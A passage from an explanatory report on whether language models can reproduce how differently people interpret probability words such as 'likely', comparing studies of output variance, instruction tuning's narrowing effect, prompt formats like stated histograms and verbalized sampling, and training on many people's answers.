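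Real models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a sufficiently high temperature would eventually produce some 60s, along with many other outputs. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between options in stated proportions, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. In 200 requests at temperature 1, it answered A every time. For some targets, its most probable token was over 1.2 million times as probable as the next (a gap of over 14 nats, or natural-log units).

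Temperature divides this gap, so getting from 14 nats to a 70/30 split requires

*T* = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

The API's maximum temperature was 2, but a temperature of 16.5 would give useless results even without that limit. At 16.5, a token 20 nats below the top token gets about 0.30 times the top token's weight. If a thousand irrelevant tokens were that far below, A and B together would keep less than 1 percent of the probability.

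### Whether the spread falls on the right words

A researcher can test whether repeated answers resemble a population by comparing their spread with the spread of human answers for each word. The researcher would ask the model for a number many times per word, calculate the standard deviation of its answers for each word, and correlate these standard deviations with those from a survey of people. If the model's answers are like a sample of readers, the correlation should be high. It could also be high for a model whose answers vary too little overall, as long as they vary most for the words that people disagree about most.

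The position of a word on the scale can make this test too easy. Answers near 0 and 100 have less room to vary, so even an agent that added random noise to its answers would be more consistent for "almost certain" than for "possible". A better test compares words with similar centres but very different levels of agreement among people, such as "even chance" and "possible".

Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, whose pooled answers varied most for "possible" and hardly at all for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". This result combines variation within each model with differences between models. Several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, had almost no variance for nearly every word except "possible", and when the prompt asked for a number alone, each settled on a single default for "possible" too. For these models, the disagreement about "possible" was between one model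 and another, so it doesn't show that any one of them contains the different readings that people have.

#### Evidence from another task

Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) applied this test properly in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, though to the impression that spelling makes rather than to probability words. They showed 217 people from the UK pairs of tweets such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". Participants rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. Each tweet received about 22 ratings for each attribute. The researchers then prompted 12 models the same number of times, mostly at temperature 1.

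The models' average ratings correlated well with people's, but the models' ratings of the same tweet varied much less. The table gives the standard deviation of each tweet's ratings, averaged over the tweets.

| | Formality | Carefulness | Writer's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.5 years |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 years |

Even these small figures may overstate how much a model varies when the request stays the same, because the researchers used four slightly different wordings and varied the order of the tweets.

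The models' ratings also varied only slightly more, if at all, on the tweets that people disagreed about. Nguyen and Rosseel correlated each model's standard deviations with the human ones across tweets and found correlations from 0.08 to 0.30. For the difference in rating between the two spellings, which removes much of the effect of a tweet's content, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.19.

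Even a perfect model would not have reached a correlation of 1.0, because a standard deviation estimated from 22 ratings has a random error of about 15 percent, or some 2.5 points here. The formality ratings of the six example tweets have standard deviations between 11 and 21, which typically differ from their average by about 4 points. If those six are representative, random error accounts for a good part of the apparent differences between tweets, and a model with exactly the human spread might reach a correlation of only about 0.6, twice what the best model reached.

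The answer format also differed, since people moved a slider while the models wrote numbers, mostly multiples of 5. That could distort the spread a little but is unlikely to have cut it by more than half. Nguyen and Rosseel note that prompting one model many times is closer to asking the same person repeatedly than to asking different people. Their results suggest that a model's repeated answers vary fairly little, and that where they do vary is a poor guide to where people disagree.

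### Whether each run resembles one person

A second test uses the fact that a reader's numbers for different words belong together. Suppose there are two readers. One puts "likely" at 60 and "very likely" at 70, and the other puts them at 80 and 90. Now a model answers each word in a separate conversation and reproduces both distributions perfectly, with 60 and 80 equally common for "likely", and 70 and 90 equally common for "very likely". Pairing the answers at random gives four combinations:

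| "Likely" | "Very likely" | Does a reader give this pair? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | Yes |
| 60 | 90 | No |
| 80 | 70 | No |
| 80 | 90 | Yes |

Half of the pairs match neither reader, and a quarter put "very likely" below "likely", which neither reader would do. Answers from separate requests can match a survey on each word but, when combined, form a set that no believable respondent would give.

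To run the test, a researcher would ask for all the words in one conversation, start afresh, and repeat the process perhaps a hundred times. Each run would then be a candidate reader. A simple statistic is the average of a run's numbers for, say, five positive words. Suppose that each word has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, and that the correlation between any two words is 0.5, because people who read one positive word as strong tend to read the others that way too. The standard deviation of people's averages is then

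10 × √((1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5) ≈ 7.7 points

If the numbers for the five words vary independently, the high and low answers partly cancel, and the figure drops to 10 / √5, or about 4.5 points. The averages should vary by nearly 8 points if the runs resemble a sample of readers, and stay close together if they resemble one undecided reader. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but researchers could calculate the real one from any survey in which each person rated all the words, including Kucharski's.

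A weakness of the test is that, in a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text from which it computes the later ones, so a random high number for the first word may raise all the others. People filling in a questionnaire also try to stay consistent with their earlier answers, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison. Changing the order of the words would help show how much the later answers depend on the first.

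Only one result in the studies of probability words comes close to this test. GPT-4 gave closely matching answers in four runs of Maloney and colleagues' medical task. One person repeating the task would probably answer that consistently, but four different people would not. Four runs of an old model are weak evidence, but they favour a single reader over a population.

### Why 19 models are not 19 readers

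If one model gives nearly constant answers, researchers can use many models and treat each as a reader, but the models lack the independence of people in a survey. A survey's spread is informative because its respondents form their views more or less separately. Developers train language models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, and 11 of the 19 models in the results of Petridis and colleagues came from one company. The band around the average in those results is therefore less informative than the spread in a human survey, although the two look alike.

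When answers are correlated, a group contains less information than its size suggests. If *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ* between their departures from the true average, the effective number of independent models is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nineteen models with a correlation of 0.2 between them are equivalent to about four independent models, and with a correlation of 0.5, to about two. The actual correlation is unknown.

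Some of the differences between models also have no counterpart among readers. Four of the 19 models did worse at turning numbers into words and back than if they had always answered 50. If such models give an unusual number for "likely", it may be because they handle the task badly. Providers also set different default temperatures. The distribution depends on which models exist and which ones the researchers choose. If OpenAI released five more versions of GPT-5, the "population" would shift towards that family's numbers, even though human readers still understood the word as before.

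### Why training narrows the answers

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Many people wrote that text, so one might expect a base model's probabilities to reflect their differences. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. There is good evidence that this later training narrows the range of answers, but researchers agree less about why.

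Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They asked each model 200 times to choose among two or five options in stated proportions. They then measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and obtained proportions. If the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model always chooses A, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. The table gives averages over five targets.

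| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen model's distance from the target was 0.8 for five equally likely options, 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.3 for the 70/30 split, the same distances it would have if it always gave the most probable answer. The tuned Llama model didn't follow this pattern at the 70/30 split, where it was closer to the target than its base model, with a distance of 0.02 instead of 0.15.

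Further experiments suggest that instruction training, rather than additional training in general, increases the distance. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a model from each stage, the average distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5 that had received trillions of additional tokens of code and text, but no instruction training, scored 0.17, slightly better than its base.

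Jang and colleagues also took the difference between the weights of the base and tuned Qwen models and added varying amounts of it to the base. The distance grew as they added more. At 125 percent of the difference, the answers were even narrower than the released model's.

These are small models, and choosing A or B in stated proportions is not the same as interpreting "likely". The experiment is a harsher test in one respect, because it asks for variation. A prompt that asks what "likely" means doesn't ask the model to answer as a randomly chosen reader, so giving the same best estimate every time is sensible. Jang and colleagues asked explicitly for variation and still got little from GPT-4o. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of replies, and when they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52 percent.

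Using base models would not solve the problem either. All three did badly on the uneven five-option targets. Nguyen and Rosseel tried base models in a pilot and dropped them for poor performance, such as returning no ratings. Even if a base model has learned how different readers interpret a word, a simple question may not elicit that variety.

#### A preference for the familiar

One proposed cause is that the annotators who judge the replies systematically favour familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They link this bias to established findings in cognitive psychology and report that it appears in preference datasets. If annotators choose the more conventional of two equally good replies, the model learns to give conventional replies.

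A small calculation shows how this could narrow the answers for a probability word. Preference training commonly rewards replies that people like but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. Suppose that all the numbers for "likely" are equally good, and that the only difference in reward is a bonus of *α* times the logarithm of a number's original probability *p*. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are proportional to

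*p* raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + *α*/*β*). Suppose a base model matches the ten invented readers, with 30 percent on 80, 20 percent on 60 and 10 percent on each of five other numbers. If *α* is four times *β*, the exponent is 5, and the trained model answers 80 about 87 percent of the time and 60 about 11 percent. The other five numbers share the remaining 2 percent, although half of the readers chose one of them. This happens even if annotators only find 80 slightly more familiar than 65 and don't think it is a better answer.

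Collecting more judgements wouldn't fix this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would preserve it, because the preferences themselves are biased.

But typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's developers say the tuned version of its 7B model had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, yet its answers still became much narrower. OLMo-2's answers also began to narrow before its preference training. Something in the supervised examples must contribute, perhaps that they usually show one good reply to a prompt rather than the range of replies different people would give.

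Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow the answers, though. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, outputs were too similar to one another or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could bring their diversity closer to the target from either direction. A developer who had thousands of readers' individual numbers for "likely" could therefore probably train a model to reproduce their spread, at least for that word.

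A model that gives a narrow set of answers may still have information about the wider distribution. GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 split accurately in a single reply, even though it answered A every time it had to draw from that split.

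## How the request changes the spread

GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but couldn't sample from it, so changing the question may recover more of the readers' disagreement than changing the sampling settings. *PRISM* (2026) likewise traces the lack of variety partly to training, not only to decoding.

Each way of asking for a number rests on an assumption about what the number represents. The table lists seven requests, the assumption behind each, and the kind of task used to test the request in the studies below.

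| Request | What it treats the number as | Task in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| One integer | The right answer for the word | Probability words |
| A number with reasons | One reader's considered judgement | Probability words |
| A range | One reader's vagueness, or the middle of a group | Factual questions and a letter puzzle |
| Counts out of 100 readers | A description of a population | Opinion surveys and book ratings |
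| Several answers with probabilities | A draw from a distribution that the prompt may not define | Questions with many valid answers |
| Roles for different readers | The answer of one kind of person | Opinion surveys and book ratings |
| Free text, scored afterwards | Whatever the scoring rule extracts | Probability words |

Only the results for single integers, reasons and scored text come from tests of probability words. The other results are about opinions or facts, and may not hold for "likely".

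### One integer, labelled correct

Petridis and colleagues used a basic prompt that requires only a single integer as the answer. The prompt implies that the word has one best number but doesn't define "best", so a model could reasonably give a mean, a median or a mode.

The prompt in the study by Belem and colleagues implies more strongly that there is one correct answer. They list the 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, ask for a single number and end the prompt with the words "Correct answer:". In ordinary writing, that label introduces the one option that a quiz or an exam accepts. A model that predicts text well should therefore put most of its probability on the number most likely to appear in an answer key. Its answers would then be nearly constant even if it had learned exactly how readers differ in interpreting the word.

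The same prompt asks for a judgement "in your opinion", which works in the opposite direction. The prompt closely follows the form that the human participants saw, which makes the comparison fairer. But people answer from their own habits of speech whatever the label says, so the frame could narrow a model's answers without narrowing the human spread. Replacing the last line with "This participant's answer:" would be a simple way to test this.

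The list of options matters more for words near the ends of the scale than for "likely". Someone who would put "almost impossible" at 2 percent has to choose between 0 and 5, and 0 means the speaker is certain.

Belem and colleagues tested one change to the prompt, leaving out its two worked examples. The table gives the interquartile range in points at temperature 1, compared with 15 for humans. It omits GPT-4o because of the probability that model assigned to outputs other than numbers.

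| Model | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.15 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.00 | 11.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.08 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.54 | 21.92 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.62 | 11.54 |

The examples had no consistent effect on the spread, but they had a large effect on which model looked most human. With the examples, Llama 3 70B's agreement with people over 13 words was 25.1 percent, well ahead of GPT-4o's 19.1 percent. Without them, on the same words and statements, Llama's agreement fell to 18.3 percent and GPT-4o's rose to 22.3 percent.

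### A number with reasons

Petridis and colleagues repeated their experiment with a longer prompt. It used the same scale but asked for a JSON object, a structured reply with named fields, containing a number and a reason three or four sentences long. Asking for a reason treats the number as a considered judgement that one reader could defend.

Most models became more consistent when they gave reasons. The variance for "very unlikely" fell clearly in every model whose answers had varied much before. But the models also differed more from one another, and some of the smaller open ones, such as Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, seemed to move away from the human averages for "possible" and "probable". The models still tended to give higher numbers than people, though in 13 of the 19 models, giving reasons reduced the difference in that tendency between negative and positive words.

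Asking for reasons can reduce the spread within each model and increase the spread between models, while leaving the spread of the pooled answers unchanged. Suppose two models each answer 60 half of the time and 80 the other half. If asking for reasons makes one of them always answer 60 and the other always answer 80, the variance within each model falls from 100 to 0, and the variance between their averages rises from 0 to 100. A histogram of all the replies looks the same before and after. A researcher who used only one of these models would see all the variation disappear.

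#### The exception for "possible"

Asking for reasons sharply increased the variance of answers for "possible" in several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, whose answers otherwise hardly varied. Petridis and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a bare number uses one default interpretation, whereas explaining the answer may bring up several interpretations of "possible", with different ones determining the number in different replies. If so, the models have information about both human senses of the word that the shorter prompt doesn't reveal.

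This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The researchers measured variance and did not test whether the answers formed two peaks, which variance alone can't show. Two separate senses would produce something like an equal split between 30 and 70, which has a standard deviation of 20 points. General indecision would produce something like an even scatter from 15 to 85, which has almost exactly the same standard deviation.

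Each combination of model, word and prompt also had only ten replies. If a model used the literal sense of "possible" in one reply out of five, that sense would be absent from all ten replies about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). A hundred replies would almost always include it, and would be enough to show whether the middle of the scale was empty.

Petridis and colleagues describe the explanation as coming before the final answer, but their prompt lists the "number" field first and the "reason" field second. A model that fills in the fields in that order writes its number before its reason, so the written reason can't influence the number. Newer models may reason privately before they reply, which could still produce the effect. Otherwise the effect must come from the prompt itself, for example because a model answers differently when it has to justify the number afterwards. Swapping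 the two fields would help separate these explanations.

#### When reasons cause mistakes

Some of the extra variance came from outright errors. When the models had to explain their answers, GPT-5.4-nano reversed the scale for "impossible" and gpt-oss-20b misunderstood its task.

One such reply can produce a large spread by itself. If a model answers 0 for "impossible" nine times and 90 once, the standard deviation of its answers is 27 points, more than the spread of any phrase in Kucharski's quiz. Someone who saw only that figure might think the model had captured wide disagreement about a word on which people hardly differ. Asking for explanations is useful because reading them exposes the mistake.

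Petridis and colleagues used one wording for each prompt. They acknowledge that they didn't test paraphrases, so some of the differences could come from details of the wording rather than the request for reasons.

### A range

Asking a model which percentages "likely" covers could produce either the range one reader would accept or the spread of answers across readers. The invented reader who said 70 might accept anything from 60 to 80, whereas the whole group's answers run from 50 to 90. A model's answer of "60 to 80" could be that reader's range or the middle half of the ten readers' answers, since the two are the same in this example.

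Asking for quantiles of the readers' answers removes this ambiguity. The prompt could ask for the median, the number below which a quarter of readers would answer, and the number above which a quarter would answer. For the ten readers, the lower and upper quartiles are 60 and 80. Quantiles can still hide a gap in the answers. If eight people put "possible" at 5 and twelve put it at 50, the lower and upper quartiles are 5 and 50, but they are the same for six readers who answered 5, 5, 20, 35, 50 and 50, two of whom fall in between.

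Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, developed prompts that separate two kinds of uncertainty. "Imprecise probability" is a family of theories that represent uncertainty with a range or set of probabilities where one number would claim too much precision. They tried four kinds of request:

- Betting prices: the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that returns $1 if a given answer is correct. The prices for all the answers must add up to $1.
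- Probability intervals: the model gives the smallest probability it considers plausible for an answer and the largest it considers defensible.
- Credal sets: several models, or several runs of one model, each give a probability, and the lowest and highest form the range.
- Possibility scores: the model rates how plausible each answer is from 0 to 1. Several answers can score 1, so the scores needn't add up to anything, much like the membership functions that psychologists measure.

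The researchers tested these requests on an artificial puzzle in which GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule for transforming strings of letters. They put random letters of the output in lower case, so that the same input could have several valid outputs, and varied how often this happened. Betting prices became more spread out as the number of valid outputs grew, while the probability intervals stayed roughly the same width. When they kept the random lower-casing fixed and gave the model more examples of the rule, the intervals narrowed as its errors fell.

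The two requests therefore measured different things. The prices varied more when more answers were acceptable, and the intervals were wider when the model had less information.

On real questions, the benefit of intervals depended on the model. The researchers measured how often a score ranked a correct answer as more certain than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, intervals scored 0.786 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary statement of confidence. For GPT-5, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.862 and 0.859.

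None of these experiments tests how readers interpret "likely". A wide interval in them indicates uncertainty about whether an answer is right, but a model can assign high confidence to the claim that readers disagree. The betting prompt would be the easier one to adapt to ask about that disagreement. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a reader drawn at random from the ten answers 80. Its fair price is 30 cents, a ticket for 60 is worth 20 cents, and tickets for the other five numbers are worth 10 cents each. A full set of prices therefore states a distribution of readers' answers, which anyone with survey data can check.

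### Counts out of a hundred readers

The most direct way to get the distribution of readers' answers is to ask the model how many out of 100 readers would give each number. The model then replies with a histogram, serving as a source of information about readers rather than as a reader itself. Even if it returns the same histogram every time, that histogram could represent the readers' disagreement perfectly.

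Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of request on opinion surveys and book ratings. They used 100 contentious questions from American surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new collection in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. Each question had a few fixed options. Models from 2024 had to reproduce the answers of a named group, such as Democrats or women, in three ways:

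- The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to each option as its next token.
- The model wrote a sequence of 30 answers, such as "ABBBA", as if 30 members of the group had replied.
- The model stated the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

The researchers scored each result by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

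| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model scored best when it stated percentages. Token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which scored 0.363 (lower is better). Adjusting the temperature lowered GPT-4's token-probability score to 0.273 but hardly helped Llama 3 70B. Putting all the probability on the group's most common answer scored worst, at 0.712. Yet that strategy earns the highest possible proportional agreement, so the ranking of strategies depends on the measure.

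Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", meaning that a model can describe a distribution better than it can simulate it. When the models wrote a sequence instead of describing the distribution, the distance was 44 percent larger for Opus and 21 percent larger for GPT-4.

Part of this gap comes from the small sample. Even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution had an average distance of 0.115 from it. If this sampling error combines with the model's own error as independent errors usually do, 30 draws from GPT-4's stated percentages would have a distance of about √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256, which accounts for over half of the increase from 0.229 to the 0.278 it scored. The rule is only approximate for this measure, but it suggests GPT-4 was a better simulator than the 21 percent implies. The same calculation leaves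 most of Opus's gap unexplained.

The researchers also had people guess the percentages. On the American surveys and the books, people's guesses had a distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Opus. Meister and colleagues are not impressed that the models came closer, because people are known to be poor judges of what others think, and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

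Probability words could be harder or easier than opinion surveys. A question about "likely" has 21 or 101 possible answers where an opinion survey has a handful, so there are more shares to get wrong. But the answers lie on a scale, so nearly right ones are still useful. Total variation ignores the scale and treats 10 and 75 as equally far from 80, so the Wasserstein distance is a better score for numbers.

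### The ten readers recovered two ways

An invented example shows how much the request could matter. A model answers a single-number question about "likely" ten times. In a separate conversation, it states how many out of 100 readers would give each number. The table compares both results with the ten readers' answers.

| Number | Ten readers | Stated histogram | Ten single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
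| 50 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 55 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 65 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 70 | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 75 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 80 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 90 | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The Wasserstein distance between two groups of ten answers is easy to calculate by hand. It is the average absolute difference between the answers when both groups are sorted and paired in order.

| | Sorted answers |
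|---|---|
| Readers | 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 80, 80, 80, 90 |
| Stated histogram | 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, 80, 80, 80, 90 |
| Single answers | 65, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 70, 75 |

The histogram's values differ from the readers' by 5 points in two pairs and by 10 in one, so its distance is 20 / 10 = 2 points. The single answers differ by 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 0, 10, 10, 10 and 15, so their distance is 100 / 10 = 10 points. Answering 70 every time would give a distance of 11, so the ten single answers were only one point closer to the readers than that.

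| | Stated histogram | Ten single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 2 points | 10 points |
| Total variation distance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error of the mean | 2 points | 1 point |

The readers' mean is 69, compared with 70 for the repeated single answers and 71 for the histogram. Judged by the mean alone, the single answers are more accurate, but they miss nearly all of the readers' disagreement.

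Ten new readers drawn at random from a large population with these shares would differ from it by about 4 points on average. The histogram is therefore as close as we could expect a small survey to be, and the single answers are much further away.

A stated distribution can have a believable width but be in the wrong place. If the histogram had the same shape but sat 10 points higher, its distance would be 12 points, and the repeated single answers would be closer.

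Someone who needs individual answers, for instance to simulate a survey, can sample them from the model's stated histogram with an ordinary random-number generator. Meister and colleagues recommend this method for models that describe a distribution better than they simulate it. The samples reproduce the spread for one word, but sampling each word separately would still mix different people's vocabularies within one simulated respondent.

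### Whether the model is reciting a survey

A model might produce a good histogram for "likely" by reproducing a published table, without having learned from ordinary writing how readers differ. Results from several surveys of probability words are public, and some are probably in models' training data.

If the model is recalling a published survey, how much that matters depends on the claim. A correctly remembered survey is a good answer to how readers interpret "likely". But its accuracy isn't evidence that the model could answer as well for a phrase nobody has surveyed, or that it has learned the different ways people use the word. The same objection applies to single numbers, since Mosteller and Youtz's averages have been in print since 1990.

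The best test would be to survey readers about phrases missing from the published lists, such as "a decent shot" or "on the cards", and ask models for histograms before releasing the results. A model that relied on memory should do much worse on these phrases than on "likely" and "probable". The new phrases should be about as common in everyday language as the old ones, since a model may also do badly on a phrase because it is rare.

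Fagen-Ulmschneider's data for "almost no chance" have a surprisingly large spread, which about four people misreading the question could explain. A model that says three readers in a hundred would take the phrase to mean 95 percent is probably reproducing the survey's errors, because nobody who understands the phrase means 95 percent by it.

The book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected come closer to such a test because they were new. Naming a political or demographic group helped models less with the books than with the published opinion surveys. That would be expected if the models remembered the surveys, but the people who guessed the percentages showed the same difference, and they had presumably not memorised any survey tables. Tastes in books may just be harder to infer from someone's politics than opinions on public issues are.

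### Several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, which lies between requesting a single answer and requesting a full histogram. The user asks the model for a varied set of answers with a probability for each, and the model needs no further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities", then drawing one at random according to the model's stated probabilities.

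A prompt that asks for several numbers for a probability word, each with its own probability, has to define those probabilities. A model that lists "80, probability 0.3" might mean that 30 percent of readers would say 80, that 80 has a 30 percent chance of being the right answer, or that it would itself give that answer 30 percent of the time. The answers represent a population of readers only under the first interpretation. The definition hardly matters in a request for jokes, where the aim is variety, but here the probabilities are the result being measured.

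Limiting the list to five answers also leaves out some readers. The ten gave seven different numbers, so a list of five can match at most eight of the ten readers.

An independent comparison makes it doubtful that the probabilities add much variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that simply asked for all the answers, using questions with many valid answers. The table gives the percentage of answers covered when the model could give up to 50.

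| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| The same prompt, with probabilities added | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 |

Adding probabilities made little difference for Llama and slightly reduced GPT-4o's coverage. The original prompt did worse than the plain list for both models. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for many answers in one reply, which lets the model take its earlier answers into account and avoid repeating them.

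This test has little bearing on how well the method would work for "likely". A model could get full coverage by listing all 101 possible answers, without any information about readers. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities match the readers' shares, which is what matters here. Meister and colleagues' results for stated percentages are more relevant, though they come from older models.

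### Roles for different readers

A researcher can also ask the model to answer in several roles, such as a nurse, a student and a retired lawyer, and combine the replies. This assumes that each role has a characteristic number and that the roles differ as real readers do.

Survey evidence suggests that asking a model to play demographic roles would recover very little of the disagreement about "likely". In Kucharski's quiz, American and British respondents differed by about two points on such a word. In a sample split equally between the two nationalities, that gap contributes 1 to a total variance of 106, so a model that played both accurately would reproduce about 1 percent of the variance. If its simulated Americans and Britons differed by 15 points, its spread would be closer to the real one, but only because it exaggerated the difference between nationalities.

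Models tend to exaggerate a group's traits when asked to answer as its members. Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats how likely they were to read a book. The models chose "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for real Democrats. They chose "very likely" 25 percent of the time, twice as often as real Democrats did. The models' answers apparently reflected a stereotype of Democrats as keen readers.

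The researchers also showed each model the group's actual answers to the five most similar questions, which brought the book ratings much closer to those of real Democrats. Across all the questions, seeing these answers improved the results of every model except GPT-3.5, and it also helped people who did the same task.

For probability words, a more promising role would describe a reader by the numbers they give other words. The prompt could state that someone puts "probable" at 60 and "very likely" at 75, then ask where this person puts "likely". People who read one positive word as strong tend to read others that way too, so these numbers should be far more informative than a job or a nationality. The approach needs survey data from real people, and a researcher could test it by hiding some of their answers and having the model predict them.

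### Free text, scored afterwards

A model that answers in its own words can give a range or an objection instead of a single integer. Somebody then has to turn the text into a number, and the scoring rule can still reduce the range or objection to one integer.

Some models, including Gemini, often wrote a phrase before the answer, so Belem and colleagues took the first number between 0 and 100 in the reply. This works for "The answer is 70", but it would turn "somewhere between 60 and 80" into 60, and "on a scale from 0 to 100, about 70" into 0. Such replies may have been rare because the prompt asked for a single number, but the rule would work poorly with a prompt that invited discussion. If a model always replied "60 to 80", the rule would record 60 every time, so the answers would appear to have no spread and would be 10 points below the middle of the model's range.

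Text without any numbers is worse, because the result then depends on how the scorer reads it. Suppose a model explains that "likely" means "more probable than not, but far from certain". A human scorer who turns this into 70 percent has to interpret "probable" and "certain" too. Several scorers would disagree about the same explanation, and their disagreement would look like variation in the model. Using another model as the scorer would hide the disagreement, but the result would still depend on that model's interpretation.

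A careful scheme for coding replies would record what kind of answer each one contains before extracting any numbers. Asked what "likely" means, a model might reply "It depends on who is speaking", "60 to 80" or "70", and only the last is a point estimate.

### Training on many people's answers

If no request recovers the human spread, developers can train it into the model. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) did this for next words. About 40 people had guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 short passages, and the researchers trained GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on most of the passages.

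Ordinary training supplies one correct continuation for each text. For GPT-2, Groot and colleagues replaced it with the shares of people who had given each word. If *p* is a word's share among people and *q* is the probability the model gives it, training minimises

loss = −Σ *p* log *q*

The loss is lowest when *q* equals *p* for every word, so training pushes the model to match the whole distribution. With the ten readers' numbers as the targets, a model that matched them exactly would have a loss of 1.83, using natural logarithms. A model that put 94 percent on 80 and 1 percent on each of the other six numbers would have a loss of 3.24. If 80 were the only target, the loss would be lowest with all the probability on 80. For Mistral, the researchers trained the model to match the whole distribution by making each person's answer a separate training example, so common answers appeared more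 often.

The table gives the total variation distance between the models' words and people's words on passages the models did not see during this training.

| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The original text only | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| People's most common answer | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All of people's answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the people compared with the other half | 0.443 | 0.443 |

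Training on all the answers brought Mistral most of the way to the level at which two groups of people match each other. But training on only the most common answer achieved about four fifths of that improvement, so much of the gain came from learning which words people prefer in this task, and a smaller part from learning how they differ. For GPT-2, training on all the answers added almost nothing beyond training on the most common one.

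The training substantially improved GPT-2 with only 16 answers per text. However, it made Mistral less accurate on factual questions with a single right answer. A developer who trained a model to vary its answer for "likely" would want to check that it hadn't also started varying its answers to arithmetic questions.

Kucharski's quiz could supply similar training data for probability words, with thousands of answers for each of 19 phrases. If each training example contained only one phrase, the model could learn every phrase's distribution and still give a combination of numbers that no single person would give. Putting all of one respondent's answers into each example would also teach the model which numbers the same person tends to give.

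## Which meaning of the number suits which use

The right target for a model's answer depends on what the user will do with it. A model trained to reproduce the spread of readers' answers would be useful to a pollster but much less useful to a patient asking what their doctor meant by "likely", who doesn't want a number drawn at random from thousands of quiz respondents.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to deal with people who disagree. In Overton pluralism, a single reply presents the range of reasonable views, so a model asked about "likely" might reply "anywhere from 55 to 85, depending on the reader". A steerable model adopts a particular view on request, so it would give the number that one forecaster uses if steered to that forecaster's view. In distributional pluralism, the model's replies over many requests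 have the same distribution as a population's, so it would say 60 on some occasions and 80 on others.

### Interpreting one speaker

The patient needs to know the probability the doctor had in mind, so the model should be steerable toward that doctor's usage. Other people's usage provides a first guess, but a few examples of the doctor's own should soon outweigh it.

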